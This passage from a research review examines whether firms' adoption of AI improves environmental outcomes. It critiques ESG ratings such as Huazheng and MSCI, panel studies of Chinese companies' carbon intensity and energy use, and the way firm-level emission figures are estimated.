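The largest difference is probably in what the researchers studied. The Chinese studies examine what happens when a firm uses AI for any purpose, or when its area becomes an AI zone. Cao and colleagues examine what happens when a firm announces a climate project that involves technology, which is rarely AI. Their comparison is also stricter, because they compare these firms with others that announced different climate efforts, such as DuPont's donation of energy-efficient building products. If those efforts also improved environmental performance,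 the technology projects could help and still show no advantage over them.

The results may not conflict. If MSCI's climate scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain as small as the one Ren and colleagues found would be 0.07 points. Cao and colleagues' two-year estimate for digital infrastructure is −0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.13, so their 95% range includes a true gain of 0.07.

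## What an ESG rating measures

An ESG rating condenses hundreds of facts about a company into one grade. The grade can rise because the company pollutes less, but also because it publishes a plan, hires more people or pays down its debts. Most of the Chinese studies use ratings from Huazheng, also called Sino-Securities.

### How Huazheng arrives at a grade

According to *The impact of digital transformation and earnings management on ESG performance*, Huazheng collects company reports, government data and news coverage and updates its ratings every quarter. Zhang (2025), in *Comparison of the Current Status of ESG Rating Systems*, describes how Huazheng calculates them. Software scores the written material, and statistical estimates fill gaps in what companies report. Huazheng combines more than 300 data items into nearly 80 indicators, then into 44 issues, 16 themes and finally the three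 parts of ESG. It weights the results, adjusts them by industry and converts the final score into a grade.

An earlier version had 26 key indicators, which Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Government Environmental Regulation and Corporate ESG Performance*, copied from Huazheng's website. Seven of them are environmental:

| Indicator | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| Environmental management system | procedures |
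| Low-carbon plan or goal | intentions |
| Green management plan | intentions |
| Carbon footprint | emissions, or whether the firm reports them |
| Sustainable products or services | what the firm sells |
| Environmental certification | an outside body's approval |
| Environmental violations | breaches of the rules |

Only the carbon footprint refers to a quantity of emissions. Huazheng lists it under green products, so it may describe a firm's products rather than its factories.

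The other 19 indicators can change the total score for reasons unrelated to the environment. The social part includes the growth rate of the workforce, so the tile factory could gain points by hiring people to run a bigger plant, even though a bigger plant emits more. The governance part includes asset quality and the risk of missing short-term debt payments. If AI makes a firm more profitable, its scores on these could rise too.

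### MSCI and financial risk

MSCI's rating measures a company's "resilience to long-term finance-related ESG risks", according to *ESG Ratings* (2024), a web page from the Chinese solar manufacturer LONGi. For each industry, according to Zhang, MSCI chooses two to seven main issues from a list of 33 and weights each at 5% to 30%. Governance counts for at least 33%. On environmental and social issues, MSCI compares a company's exposure to a risk with how well the company manages it, and takes off points for controversies. It then adjusts the result for the company's industry, and a committee reviews it before MSCI assigns a grade from AAA to CCC.

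Because the grade is relative to the industry, a cement maker graded AAA can emit far more than a bank graded BBB. If every cement maker used AI to cut emissions by 5%, their ranking would stay the same, and their grades might too. A firm can also lower its financial risk without lowering its emissions, for example by moving a factory to a country that doesn't charge for carbon.

### Why raters disagree

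*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six international raters' ESG scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores always moved together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The average was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

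To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and estimated how each rater combined them. They then divided the disagreement into three sources:

| Source | Share | How it could affect the tile factory |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | one rater looks at electricity per box, another at whether the factory has an energy policy |
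| Scope | 38% | only one rater considers lobbying |
| Weight | 6% | both consider energy and safety, but one gives energy more weight |

These figures are averages. In the pair-by-pair arithmetic decomposition, scope explains 81% of the disagreement between MSCI and KLD, an older rating popular with academics. Agreeing on weights would reduce raters' disagreement only a little, because most of it comes from what they look at and how they measure it. Only four of the six raters had an indicator for greenhouse gas emissions, and three had one for environmental reporting.

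Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they accounted for the firm and the category. If AI improves a firm's governance, the firm's environmental score might therefore rise a little, even if its environmental performance hasn't changed.

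Raters of Chinese companies agree even less. Sun, Tan and Guo (2024), in *中国主流 ESG 评级的再评估* ("A re-evaluation of China's mainstream ESG ratings"), compared eight of them using data from 2009 to 2021. The average correlation was 0.39. For Huazheng and the other seven it was only 0.35, ranging from 0.07 with CNRDS, a data provider, to 0.53 with CCXI, part of a credit-rating group. Sun and colleagues give three companies' ratings for 2021 as examples, with scores out of 100:

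| Company | Wind | SynTao | MioTech | Huazheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarNeto | A (73.7) | B− (48.4) | CC (35.1) | BB (75.4) |
| Zhengchuan | A (72.2) | C+ (44.9) | C (27.3) | CCC (69.3) |
| Dayu Irrigation | B (47.5) | B− (49.1) | CC (41.2) | B (73.5) |

Wind rates Dayu far below the other two companies, while SynTao and MioTech rate it highest. A study of whether these companies improved after adopting AI could reach different answers depending on whose ratings it used.

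The raters' methods also change over time. Huazheng's 26 key indicators have grown to 44 issues, and LSEG (2026), which publishes the former Refinitiv scores, lists model changes in its methodology. If a rater applies a new method only to new ratings, scores can jump even if the company hasn't changed. Year fixed effects remove the average jump, but AI adopters may gain more than other firms if the new indicators reward good data systems. If the rater recalculates old scores, two researchers who download the same firm's 2018 rating at different times may get different numbers. Either problem could matter when the estimated effect of AI is only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

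### Do better scores go with less pollution?

Sun and colleagues tested whether each rater's scores predicted how much environmental regulators would fine a company the following year. A Huazheng score 10 points higher was associated with fines about 4% lower, but the result was not significant at the 5% level. For SynTao, a score 10 points higher was associated with fines about 18% lower. Higher MioTech scores also predicted lower fines, but companies with higher CNRDS scores paid higher fines. Huazheng's scores were much better at predicting the next year's profit margin, which is consistent with its governance component including financial indicators.

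Fines are an imperfect test. A factory can double its CO2 emissions without breaking any rule, and inspectors may visit some firms more often than others. Raters that count past violations may also predict future fines just because some companies keep breaking the rules. The test compares different companies in the same industry and year, whereas the AI studies depend on how one company's score changes.

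In 2014, China began auditing how local officials had managed natural resources, which gave the officials a reason to press companies to pollute less. Yan and colleagues studied 988 listed companies and found that Huazheng ratings fell in areas that started these audits in 2014, compared with areas that had none. They suggest that companies spent more on environmental duties and neglected social responsibility and governance. Closer inspection may also have uncovered more violations. In either case, a company's rating could fall while it did more for the environment.

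### How a better report can raise a grade

Some rating methods reward disclosure directly. Huazheng's 26 indicators include whether a company publishes a social responsibility report, how well it discloses information and whether it monitors its own ESG performance. Guo (2019) presents a rating framework with a separate heading for environmental disclosure, covering energy use and waste gases. Refinitiv marks companies down for leaving out data that matter greatly in their industry, according to *中国 ESG 评级观察报告（2024）*, a 2024 review of ESG ratings by the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly. Zhang writes that Huazheng excludes companies it has covered for less than two years when it sets the highest and lowest scores in an industry, because newly listed companies disclose less and score lower.

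Researchers disagree about what the Huazheng rating measures. *ESG disclosure quality and firm valuation under economic policy uncertainty* uses it to measure disclosure quality, on the grounds that Chinese ratings largely reflect what firms publish. *Digital transformation and corporate ESG performance* distinguishes disclosure from performance and uses the same rating to measure performance.

Suppose the tile factory had never connected AI to its kilns. Instead, it uses a language model to gather its records and write its first full sustainability report. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that Huazheng gives its 26 indicators equal weight and scores each out of 100. The report raises three of them by 26 points each, and each therefore adds one point to the total:

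| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per box | 10 kWh | 10 kWh |
| Total emissions | 4,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| Carbon footprint indicator | 50 | 76 |
| Social responsibility report indicator | 50 | 76 |
| ESG monitoring indicator | 50 | 76 |
| Overall score | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| Grade | B | BB |

The factory really has adopted AI and everything in its report is true, but its environmental performance is the same as before.

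Few firms would need to do this to produce the results in the Chinese studies. If one adopter in 15 gained three points this way and nothing else changed, adopters' scores would rise by an average of 0.20 points, close to the 0.206 that Ren and colleagues estimated. The same assumption gives average gains of 0.25 points for the environmental score, 0.22 for the social score and 0.16 for governance, all within the margins of error of their separate estimates. AI could therefore have produced their results without reducing any pollution, though this doesn't prove that reporting explains them.

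Disclosure can lower a company's score. If Huazheng has filled a gap with an estimate close to the industry average, a company with high emissions could lose points by publishing the real figure. Such companies therefore have a reason to withhold their emissions data, whereas cleaner companies could gain points by publishing theirs.

Zhang notes that researchers often use Bloomberg's ESG scores to measure how well companies disclose ESG information, so the gains in those scores could reflect better reporting rather than better environmental performance.

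### When both measures come from the same documents

Ren and colleagues identify AI adoption from annual reports, and Huazheng's rating also draws on what companies publish, so the same sentence can affect both measures. If the tile maker writes that it uses AI to track its kilns' energy use, a researcher may record AI adoption and a rater may give credit for environmental management. The sentence's effect on each measure would be the same whether the system saved 10% of the electricity or none.

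Better report writing can also link measured AI use to ESG scores, even if no firm exaggerates. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 firms, ESG ratings do not depend on AI. Half the firms hire better report writers, who raise their firms' ESG scores by one point. Because the new reports contain more detail, a researcher finds AI use in 50% of them, compared with 40% of the other firms' reports. The researcher therefore counts 450 adopters and 550 non-adopters, with 250 firms in each group having the new writers. The adopters' scores rise by 0.10 points more on average, which is half of Ren and colleagues' estimate.

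As with exaggerated claims, firm fixed effects can't remove this error. Ren and colleagues' stricter test, which also required spending on AI in a firm's accounts, reduces the problem, but a firm still had to describe its use of AI in the annual report to count as an adopter. Using the spending data alone would reduce it further but would miss firms that rent their AI systems. The pilot-zone study avoids this problem because the government chose the zones, but companies in them may still have improved their reporting.

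### The case for using ratings

ESG scores can still be useful when raters disagree. Berg (2025) points out in *Aggregate Confusion* that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to predict, whereas a credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default. Two raters can therefore disagree because they value different things. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the scores contain a signal despite the noise, and that forcing all raters to use one method would lock in an imperfect measure. However, their main evidence for a signal concerns share returns, so we can learn little about pollution from it.

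Ratings also cover more than carbon. All six raters in Berg and colleagues' 2022 study had indicators for water and biodiversity, which a study of CO2 would miss. The ratings use information beyond what firms choose to publish. Huazheng, for example, counts environmental penalties and collects information from regulators and the media, according to *Environmental, social and governance performance and green transformation strategies for enterprises*.

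Giving credit for management systems is reasonable if those systems later reduce pollution. A tile maker that measures its emissions and sets a target this year may replace its kilns three years later, so its rating could rise before its emissions fall. Researchers can test whether firms whose ratings rose after adopting AI later emitted less.

The most practical advantage of the Wind and Huazheng ratings is coverage. Zhang reports that the number of firms with these ratings grew from over 3,400 in 2018 to over 4,800 in 2022, while SynTao's coverage stayed below 1,100 firms. Wind's ratings start only in 2017, which is one reason *Corporate ESG and total factor productivity* gives for choosing Huazheng. But some scores rest partly on estimates, because companies that disclose little are still rated.

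An ESG rating is a good outcome measure for studying whether AI helps companies satisfy investors, get cheaper loans or set up better management systems, but a poor one for studying whether AI reduces emissions. If researchers have nothing better, they should at least use the rating's environmental score and show which of its indicators changed. A rise due to fewer violations is better evidence than one due to new plans and certificates.

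Researchers could also look separately at firms that already published full sustainability reports before they adopted AI, since those firms have less to gain from better reporting. A second rater is most useful if its scores have some record of predicting environmental harm, as SynTao's and MioTech's do for fines. Researchers should record when they downloaded the ratings and which version of the method the rater used. The most convincing check is an outcome that neither the company nor the rater produces, such as regulators' pollution readings, because a better report can't change it.

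## Studies of carbon, energy and pollution

Chinese listed companies that adopt AI emit slightly less carbon per yuan of revenue, about 2% less in the study with the fullest results. None of the panel studies clearly shows that adopters' total greenhouse gas emissions fall, because most measure intensity. Two report lower total energy use, but one relies on implausible energy figures and the other counts ordinary machinery as AI.

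### Emissions per unit of revenue

Wu and Zhou had reviewers read annual reports to find real uses of AI, and measured each company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions per 10,000 yuan of revenue. These averaged 475 kg across 24,755 firm-years. In a regression with firm and year fixed effects, adopting AI lowered emissions per 10,000 yuan of revenue by 9.4 kg, or 2.0%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.0% decrease to a 0.1% increase, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

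Most of the estimated cut is in Scope 1 emissions, which come from fuel that companies burn themselves and from their industrial processes. Scope 2 intensity fell by only 1.5 kg, which leaves about 7.9 kg for Scope 1. A system that mainly saves electricity, such as Veolia's, would have lowered Scope 2 emissions instead.

The cut may also be brief. Across the full sample, it was statistically significant only in the year of adoption and the year after. As a test, Wu and Zhou moved every firm's adoption date one year later, and the estimate shrank to 2.7 kg. They take this as a sign that their original dates were right. But if the cut lasted, most of it should still have appeared, since the firms were still using AI in the years that counted as adoption. The effect may fade quickly, or part of it may be due to chance.

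Wu and Zhou conclude that AI lowers intensity mainly in growing firms. They identify these firms from their cash flows: a growing firm invests and raises outside finance, while a mature one invests but pays money back to lenders and owners. As a check, they classified the firms again by revenue growth, capital spending, retained earnings and age. The table shows the change in kilograms per 10,000 yuan, with 95% margins of error:

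| Stage | Classified by cash flow | Classified by the other four measures |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | −15.5 (± 17.7) | −9.6 (± 11.2) |
| Mature | −1.9 (± 11.9) | −16.3 (± 20.2) |
| Declining | −21.0 (± 27.5) | +6.6 (± 39.5) |

The paper presents its second set of results as confirming the first, but the three stages rank in a completely different order. Growing firms don't have the largest cut in either set. Only their estimates are significant at the 10% level, which is a weak reason to think that AI works better for them.

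In another panel, *AI Adoption and Carbon Intensity* (Houde and Wang, 2026) also found that Chinese firms' carbon intensity fell after they adopted AI.

The European evidence is weaker. He and Yang's estimate for European industries remained statistically insignificant when they limited the influence of extreme values or compared changes between 2021 and 2023. They describe meaningful reductions in energy-intensive manufacturing and some services, but they give no estimates for these groups in the main text.

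He and Yang's data may also contain errors. They treat a Eurostat code that covers nearly all industries except finance as manufacturing, so their adoption figures for manufacturers may describe the average business. They also report 671 observations, although 327 country-industry combinations can supply at most 654 over two years, so some entries are probably duplicates.

The metered study of Veolia's wastewater plants is still the best evidence on individual European firms. Cao and colleagues' count of climate-related incidents is the closest equivalent for American firms, and it didn't fall significantly after companies announced digital projects.

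### Yearly cuts in emissions

In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, emissions rise before they fall, but the researchers did not look for a turning point in their data. They fitted a straight-line relationship to 26,475 firm-years from 3,404 Chinese listed companies between 2013 and 2023, measuring AI by firms' yearly AI patent applications on a logarithmic scale.

Li and colleagues' main outcome is how much a firm cut its total emissions since the year before, divided by its average revenue over the two years. This measure tracks total emissions more closely than ordinary intensity does. The tile factory's emissions rose from 4,000 to 4,320 tonnes while its revenue grew from €10 million to €12 million, so it would score −29 tonnes per million euros. Its revenue per tonne of emissions, their second outcome, would increase by 11%.

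A higher score on the main measure doesn't show that emissions fell. A firm also scores higher if its emissions rise by 100 tonnes instead of 200, or if they rise by the same amount but its revenue grows faster.

Without any adjustment, the coefficient on AI is 0.138. It drops to 0.029 with fixed effects for industry, year, province and city, and is 0.030 with controls for firm size, debt, profit and other characteristics. So differences in industry, location and year accounted for almost four-fifths of the raw association. The raw gaps in ESG ratings shrank by about the same proportion.

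The association might shrink further if the regression included a separate baseline for each firm (a firm fixed effect). Li and colleagues describe their model as two-way fixed-effects, but their stated equation has no firm fixed effects. It therefore compares different firms in the same industry, place and year, and does not isolate what happened when a particular firm started using AI.

Suppose two tile makers operate in the same city. One is well run, files an AI patent every year and cuts its emissions by 20 tonnes per million euros annually, as it did before it had any patents. The other has no AI patents and cuts 10 tonnes per million euros annually. The equation would treat the 10-tonne difference as an effect of AI. With a firm fixed effect, the first company's baseline would be its own steady 20 tonnes, so the estimated effect of AI would be zero.

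The main outcome removes part of this problem because it measures changes in emissions, not how much a firm emitted to begin with. But it still reflects lasting differences in how fast firms cut emissions. Revenue per tonne doesn't remove firms' initial differences, so the positive result for that outcome (0.024) could mean that firms with AI patents were cleaner all along.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because Li and colleagues don't give the score's unit. A firm that goes from no AI patent applications in a year to one would score 0.021 higher, compared with an average of 0.79, but readers can't convert this into tonnes.

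Their results over time are also hard to reconcile. They find no significant effect before 2018 and a coefficient about 0.035 higher from 2018 on. But when they drop 2020–2023 to exclude the pandemic, the overall coefficient rises to 0.051, even though five of the seven remaining years are from before 2018. For both results to hold, the effect would have to have been unusually strong in 2018 and 2019 and then much weaker.

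### Total emissions and the rebound

Wu and Zhou don't estimate the effect on total emissions, but we can calculate it roughly using another of their regressions, in which AI adoption raised revenue per employee by 2.8%. If the workforce stayed the same size, revenue also rose by 2.8%, and total emissions rose by about 0.7% (1.028 × 0.980 ≈ 1.007). The two estimates behind this calculation are uncertain enough that total emissions could easily have fallen.

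The only direct estimate of the rebound, about 50%, is in the abstract of Wenjun Wang's *AI Adoption and Carbon Emissions*, but the abstract doesn't include the estimation method. The paper is apparently an earlier version of the 2026 paper with Houde, and the figure is no longer in the 2026 abstract.

If Wang used the usual definition, a firm that cut its intensity by 2% would lower its total emissions by about 1%. The rough calculation from Wu and Zhou's figures implies a rebound of about 140%. Neither number is reliable enough to show whether adopters' total emissions rise or fall, and Wang's can't be treated as an established estimate without its method.

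*Reducing carbon emission at the corporate level* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting a fall in total emissions. It found that AI adoption significantly lowered "carbon emissions" at Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2021, but it is unclear from the abstract whether this means total tonnes or tonnes per unit of revenue.

They also describe how larger scale, more research spending and a rebound from greater efficiency raise emissions, while better management, stronger finances and easier information sharing lower them. If they measure emissions in total tonnes, the reductions outweighed the increases, and this would be the best evidence that adopters' emissions fell.

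More evidence may come from *AI Adoption and the Carbon Rebound Effect*, a dataset published by Ying and Hai (2026). It covers CO2 emissions and energy use for listed Chinese industrial companies from 2010 to 2022 (29,008 firm-years), and counts a firm as an AI adopter from its first AI patent. The dataset's description does not include findings. Its environmental source gives industry-level figures, which would be a serious weakness if the researchers used them to calculate each firm's emissions. Two tile makers with the same revenue would then appear to emit the same amount, even if only one had improved its kilns.

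Studies of whole countries can give the opposite result. *The Two Tales of AI* (2026) covers 56 countries from 2013 to 2023 and links more AI activity to higher CO2 emissions, especially where AI activity is already intense. This is compatible with the firm studies because a country's total includes emissions from data centres, new businesses and growth at firms that never adopted AI. Countries with a lot of AI activity also differ from others in many ways.

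### Energy use

Unlike intensity, total energy use doesn't improve just because a firm raises its prices. *From Artificial Intelligence to Energy Reduction* (2025) examines total energy use at more than 3,800 Chinese listed companies between 2011 and 2022. The researchers converted each firm's reported use of electricity, coal, gas, other fuels, heat and water into an equivalent amount of coal. They measured AI adoption by how often AI terms appeared in annual reports.

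According to the abstract, a 1% increase in AI intensity lowers energy use by 0.48%, so a firm that doubled its AI intensity would use 28% less energy. But the coefficient in the main regression is −0.001, which implies that doubling would save about 0.07%. Comparing firms in AI pilot zones or under smart manufacturing policies with similar firms elsewhere gives a saving of 0.3%. If the regressions are right, AI reduces firms' energy use, but by far too little to matter much for the climate.

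The energy figures in *From Artificial Intelligence to Energy Reduction* are a bigger problem. The average listed company is reported to use the equivalent of 1,512 kg of coal a year, which is about 12,300 kWh of electricity by the paper's conversion factor. One French wastewater plant saved more than twice that much each year with AI.

A wrong unit could explain the low average but not the small spread. If the figure were in tonnes, the average company would use a little more energy than the tile factory. But the standard deviation is only 301, or 20% of the average, even though a steelmaker can use thousands of times more energy than a software company.

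The same researchers show that listed companies' total energy use kept rising between 2012 and 2022. It might have risen faster without AI, but the increase fits poorly with Li and colleagues' positive average score, which implies that firms typically cut their emissions each year. Cleaner electricity could explain part of the difference.

*Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Energy Management, and Corporate Energy Transition* (2026) reports larger savings among Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2024. Two to three years after what it calls AI adoption, energy use was 2.0% lower, energy intensity 1.8% lower and carbon intensity 2.3% lower. If both intensity figures use the same measure of output, output hardly changed and total carbon emissions fell by about 2.5%, with no sign that higher output offset the efficiency gains.

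These results are about automation more than AI, because the main measure is the book value of machinery and equipment per employee. A tile maker would appear to adopt AI if it bought a conventional kiln or dismissed half its staff. Book value also falls as equipment ages, so the measure gives more weight to new machines. The savings could therefore come from replacing old equipment with more efficient models, whether or not these use AI. The study also uses AI investment as a share of total assets, which is closer to adoption, but the headline savings come from the machinery measure.

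### Pollution other than carbon

There is much less research on waste, water use and toxic releases than on carbon and energy. In one study, *Artificial Intelligence and Agricultural Pollution in China*, Zhao and Shen used panel data from 2010 to 2022 to examine air and water pollution by listed Chinese agricultural companies. Their semi-parametric additive model lets the data determine the shape of the relationship between AI and pollution instead of assuming a straight line.

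As AI investment increases, pollution first falls and then rises. Zhao and Shen attribute the fall to lower output. Early AI systems work badly on farms, staff struggle to use them and the investment uses up scarce money, so the company produces less. Once it overcomes these problems, it becomes more productive and expands, and pollution rises with output.

The first phase is therefore weak evidence of environmental progress. A farm company that halves its harvest and its fertiliser use pollutes less, but other farms may grow the food it no longer produces and cause the same pollution.

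The curve is also the reverse of Li and colleagues' theoretical one, in which total emissions rise and then fall. The two curves can't both describe the same firms over the same range of AI use. However, the agricultural result concerns different pollutants, and much of the sector's pollution comes from fertiliser and animal waste washing off fields. This pollution is spread over large areas and changes with the weather, so it is hard to attribute to one company. Listed companies are also a poor guide to small family farms.

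If other industries have similar curves, the usual methods could fail to detect them. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 42% of studies of AI applications report better environmental performance at firms, but that many assume a straight-line relationship. A straight line fitted to Zhao and Shen's curve would average the fall and the rise, so it might show no effect, or a benefit if most firms in the sample had only begun to invest.

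The French wastewater study gives better evidence on water quality than any of these panels because it measured ammonium, nitrate and phosphate directly. But treatment plants exist to clean water, so the result can't show whether AI makes a chemical works or a paper mill discharge less pollution.

Research on robots provides some evidence about automation. Wu and Zhou cite Li and Tian's 2023 study of Chinese manufacturers to argue that replacing labour and spending more on research help to lower emissions. That study also concerns carbon, so it doesn't fill the gap on toxic releases or waste.

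### Which firms benefit

The panels disagree about where AI or automation helps most. The table lists the groups in which each found a stronger effect, with a dash where its main findings don't mention the comparison:

| Panel | Ownership | Pollution or energy use | Size | Type of industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhou | state-owned | heavy polluters | medium | capital-intensive, not high-tech |
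| Li and colleagues | private | other industries | – | – |
| Feng and colleagues | not state-owned | other industries | – | capital-intensive, not high-tech |
| Houde and Wang | – | high-carbon | large | – |
| *From Artificial Intelligence to Energy Reduction* | private | low energy use | large | – |
| *Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Energy Management, and Corporate Energy Transition* | not state-owned | – | large | technology-intensive |

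Some of these differences are weaker than they look, because researchers often report that AI has an effect in one group and not in another when only the certainty of the estimates differs. Wu and Zhou report a significant cut for manufacturers and no significant cut for other firms, but their estimates are 9.8 kg for manufacturers and 10.6 kg for the others. Li and colleagues call the effect strongest in eastern China, although their estimate is 0.031 there and 0.036 in central China.

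The evidence on whether state-owned or private firms improve more is also weak. In Wu and Zhou's results, state-owned firms cut 7 kg more than others, with a margin of error of about 20 kg. Li and colleagues find a coefficient of 0.037 for private firms and 0.008 for state-owned ones, a gap that is also within the margin of error. Private firms do better in four of the five panels that compare ownership, but these panels include many of the same companies.

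The disagreement over heavy polluters matters more because these firms have the most emissions to cut. Wu and Zhou estimate a cut of 21.4 kg for heavy polluters and 2.9 kg for other firms, a difference just within the margin of error. The difference may partly reflect the use of kilograms, since the same percentage cut removes more kilograms at a dirtier firm. But Li and colleagues don't use percentages either, and they find almost no effect among heavy polluters.

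How the researchers measured AI may explain more. Li and colleagues counted patents, so their measure excludes AI that firms buy. Wu and Zhou used annual reports, which can show purchased AI too. If polluting firms mostly buy their AI, the patent count would leave out many of the uses most likely to save fuel.

Li and colleagues also find that AI helps more in provinces where markets play a larger role, and less in firms with a top executive who has studied or worked abroad. In a province with a typical level of market development, the coefficient on AI is 0.046 for firms without such an executive and an insignificant 0.011 for firms with one. Li and colleagues suggest that these executives misjudge local rules and conditions. This explanation is speculative, and firms that hire people with foreign experience may differ in other ways, such as exporting more.

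The clearest contrast is between capital-intensive industries, where Wu and Zhou estimate a cut of 28.2 kg, and technology-intensive ones, where they estimate an increase of 1.7 kg. The difference is larger than its margin of error, but they made many comparisons, so one such gap could arise by chance. However, Feng and colleagues also find a stronger effect in capital-intensive industries. AI plausibly saves more where companies run large furnaces, pumps and motors than where most work is done at desks.

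## Where firms' emission figures come from

The carbon studies rely on emission figures that companies report or that researchers and data companies estimate. One method for estimating the figures of Chinese listed companies divides an industry's total emissions among its firms according to their costs. A firm then appears to get cleaner when its profit margin rises, even if it burns as much fuel as before.

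### Metered, reported and estimated figures

A metered emission figure starts from a meter reading, such as the electricity use of the French wastewater plants. Converting that electricity use into emissions with a grid average adds some error, but changes in a plant's finances can't affect the result.

A reported figure is one that the company publishes. It may rest on the same meters and fuel bills, but the company decides which sites to include. Many companies publish nothing. At the time of Dialogue Earth's *The Chinese business case for cutting emissions*, most Chinese firms did not have to make climate disclosures, and the Bloomberg database it used had emissions data for only 114 Chinese listed firms. China's stock exchanges have since told several hundred of the largest companies to publish sustainability reports from 2026, but the panel data on AI and carbon end before then.

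Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Disclosure Effect, Corporate Fundamentals, and Net-zero Emission Target*, used language-processing software to examine the emissions disclosures of 4,336 Chinese listed companies from 2017 to 2022. Companies with better disclosure had higher returns on equity and less volatile share prices, so a study limited to them would over-represent financially stronger firms.

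When a firm doesn't report its emissions, researchers can estimate them from other information, and the quality of the estimate depends on that information. *The impact of peer effect of industrial robot application on enterprise carbon*, a study of Chinese listed companies, collected emissions data by hand from company reports. If a company gave no emissions figure but did disclose its use of energy, electricity and heat, the researchers calculated its emissions using official Chinese guidelines. This kind of estimate is nearly as good as a reported figure because it is based on the firm's own energy use. Weaker estimates assign each firm a share of the total for its industry or city.

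### What the AI studies used

The main studies of AI and carbon or energy differ in how much they explain about their figures:

| Study | Source it names | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhou | company reports and websites, regulators' websites | reported, according to the paper |
| Li and colleagues | CSMAR, a Chinese financial database | unclear |
| Ying and Hai | a government yearbook with industry-level data | unclear how firms get their figures |
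| *From Artificial Intelligence to Energy Reduction* | firms' disclosed energy use | reported |
| He and Yang | official European emission accounts | industry totals, no firm figures |

An emission figure from CSMAR could be reported by the firm or estimated, and Li and colleagues don't separate the two. *CSMAR ESG数据介绍与应用* ("An introduction to CSMAR's ESG data and their uses"), a set of slides for researchers by Zhang Zhongyan (2023), lists the sources of CSMAR's carbon-neutrality database, including national energy and environmental yearbooks, companies' annual and environmental reports, and an environmental research group. The slides give no formula for a firm's emissions, so they don't show which kind of figure Li and colleagues used.

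Wu and Zhou describe their sources more clearly, but their data are hard to reconcile with that description. Their 24,755 firm-years cover 12 years, an average of more than 2,000 firms a year with emissions data. Bloomberg surely missed some companies, but probably too few to explain the discrepancy.

The range of values is a stronger reason for doubt. Wu and Zhou replaced the top and bottom 1% of values with the nearest remaining value, after which emissions ranged from 153 to 1,871 kg per 10,000 yuan of revenue. A coal power station emits roughly 0.8 kg of CO2 per kWh and sells each kWh for about 0.4 yuan, so it emits about 20,000 kg per 10,000 yuan of revenue. Steel and cement companies also emit far more than 1,871 kg. Together with coal power companies, they probably make up more than 1% of Chinese listed firms, so the top of the range should be several times higher.

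The average of 475 kg is plausible. According to *Value chain carbon footprints of Chinese listed companies*, these companies emitted 1.9 billion tonnes directly in 2019 and had revenue of 49.7 trillion yuan, or about 380 kg per 10,000 yuan before counting purchased electricity. Some of the figures may have come from industry averages, which would explain why the average is realistic but varies too little between firms. But Wu and Zhou don't mention using them, so this is only a suspicion.

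### When recorded emissions follow costs

One study states plainly that it divides up industry totals. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate digital transformation and carbon emission intensity*, examined 27,196 firm-years of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2021. They measured digital transformation by the share of words in annual reports that concerned AI, big data, cloud computing and similar technologies, and found that carbon intensity fell as this share rose. They estimated each firm's emissions like this:

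Firm's emissions = industry energy use × 2.493 × (firm's operating cost ÷ industry's operating cost)

The number 2.493 converts energy, measured in tonnes of coal equivalent, into tonnes of CO2. The industry figures come from Chinese statistical yearbooks. Dividing both sides by the firm's revenue gives its carbon intensity:

Firm's intensity = (industry energy use × 2.493 ÷ industry's operating cost) × (firm's operating cost ÷ firm's revenue)

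The first bracket is the same for every firm in an industry in a given year. The second is the share of revenue spent on operating costs, which equals one minus the gross profit margin. So within an industry and year, the firm with the highest gross margin always has the lowest recorded intensity, regardless of its actual emissions.

Suppose the tile factory starts with revenue of €10 million and operating costs of €8 million, of which a tenth is electricity. Assume that the industry average is 500 tonnes of CO2 per million euros of operating cost, so the factory's recorded emissions happen to be right at first. The factory is too small to affect the industry average, and it makes the same number of boxes throughout. The table shows three ways in which it might use AI:

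| | Real emissions (tonnes) | Operating cost | Recorded emissions (tonnes) | Recorded tonnes per €1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | €8.00 million | 4,000 | 400 |
| AI replaces packing staff | 4,000 | €7.20 million | 3,600 | 360 |
| AI cuts electricity use by 10% | 3,600 | €7.92 million | 3,960 | 396 |
| AI helps the owner raise prices by 5% | 4,000 | €8.00 million | 4,000 | 381 |

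Using AI to replace packing staff changes nothing at the kilns but lowers the factory's recorded emissions and emissions intensity by 10%. Using AI to save a tenth of the electricity lowers the recorded figures by only 1%, because electricity is a small part of the factory's costs. Under this method, replacing staff would therefore wrongly appear to help the environment more than saving electricity.

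The results in Yang and colleagues' study fit this arithmetic. When a firm's return on assets rose by one percentage point, its recorded intensity fell by 2.3 units (the average was 159). More profitable firms may also waste less fuel, but the formula would produce this pattern even if they didn't.

Higher profit margins could also account for their main result. A one-standard-deviation increase in digital transformation goes with a fall in intensity of 0.9% of the average. If operating costs take up 80% of revenue, they need only fall to 79.3% to produce the same change. Digital technology could easily cut costs by that much without saving any energy.

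The shared industry figure can also make some firms' energy savings look like improvements at other firms. If a few large tile makers install efficient kilns, the industry's energy use falls and the formula lowers the estimated carbon intensity of every tile maker. Yang and colleagues report that one firm's digital transformation lowers the carbon intensity of other firms in the same industry. They attribute this to imitation, but the shared figure could produce the same result. Separate fixed effects for industry and year don't remove this problem, because the industry figure changes over time.

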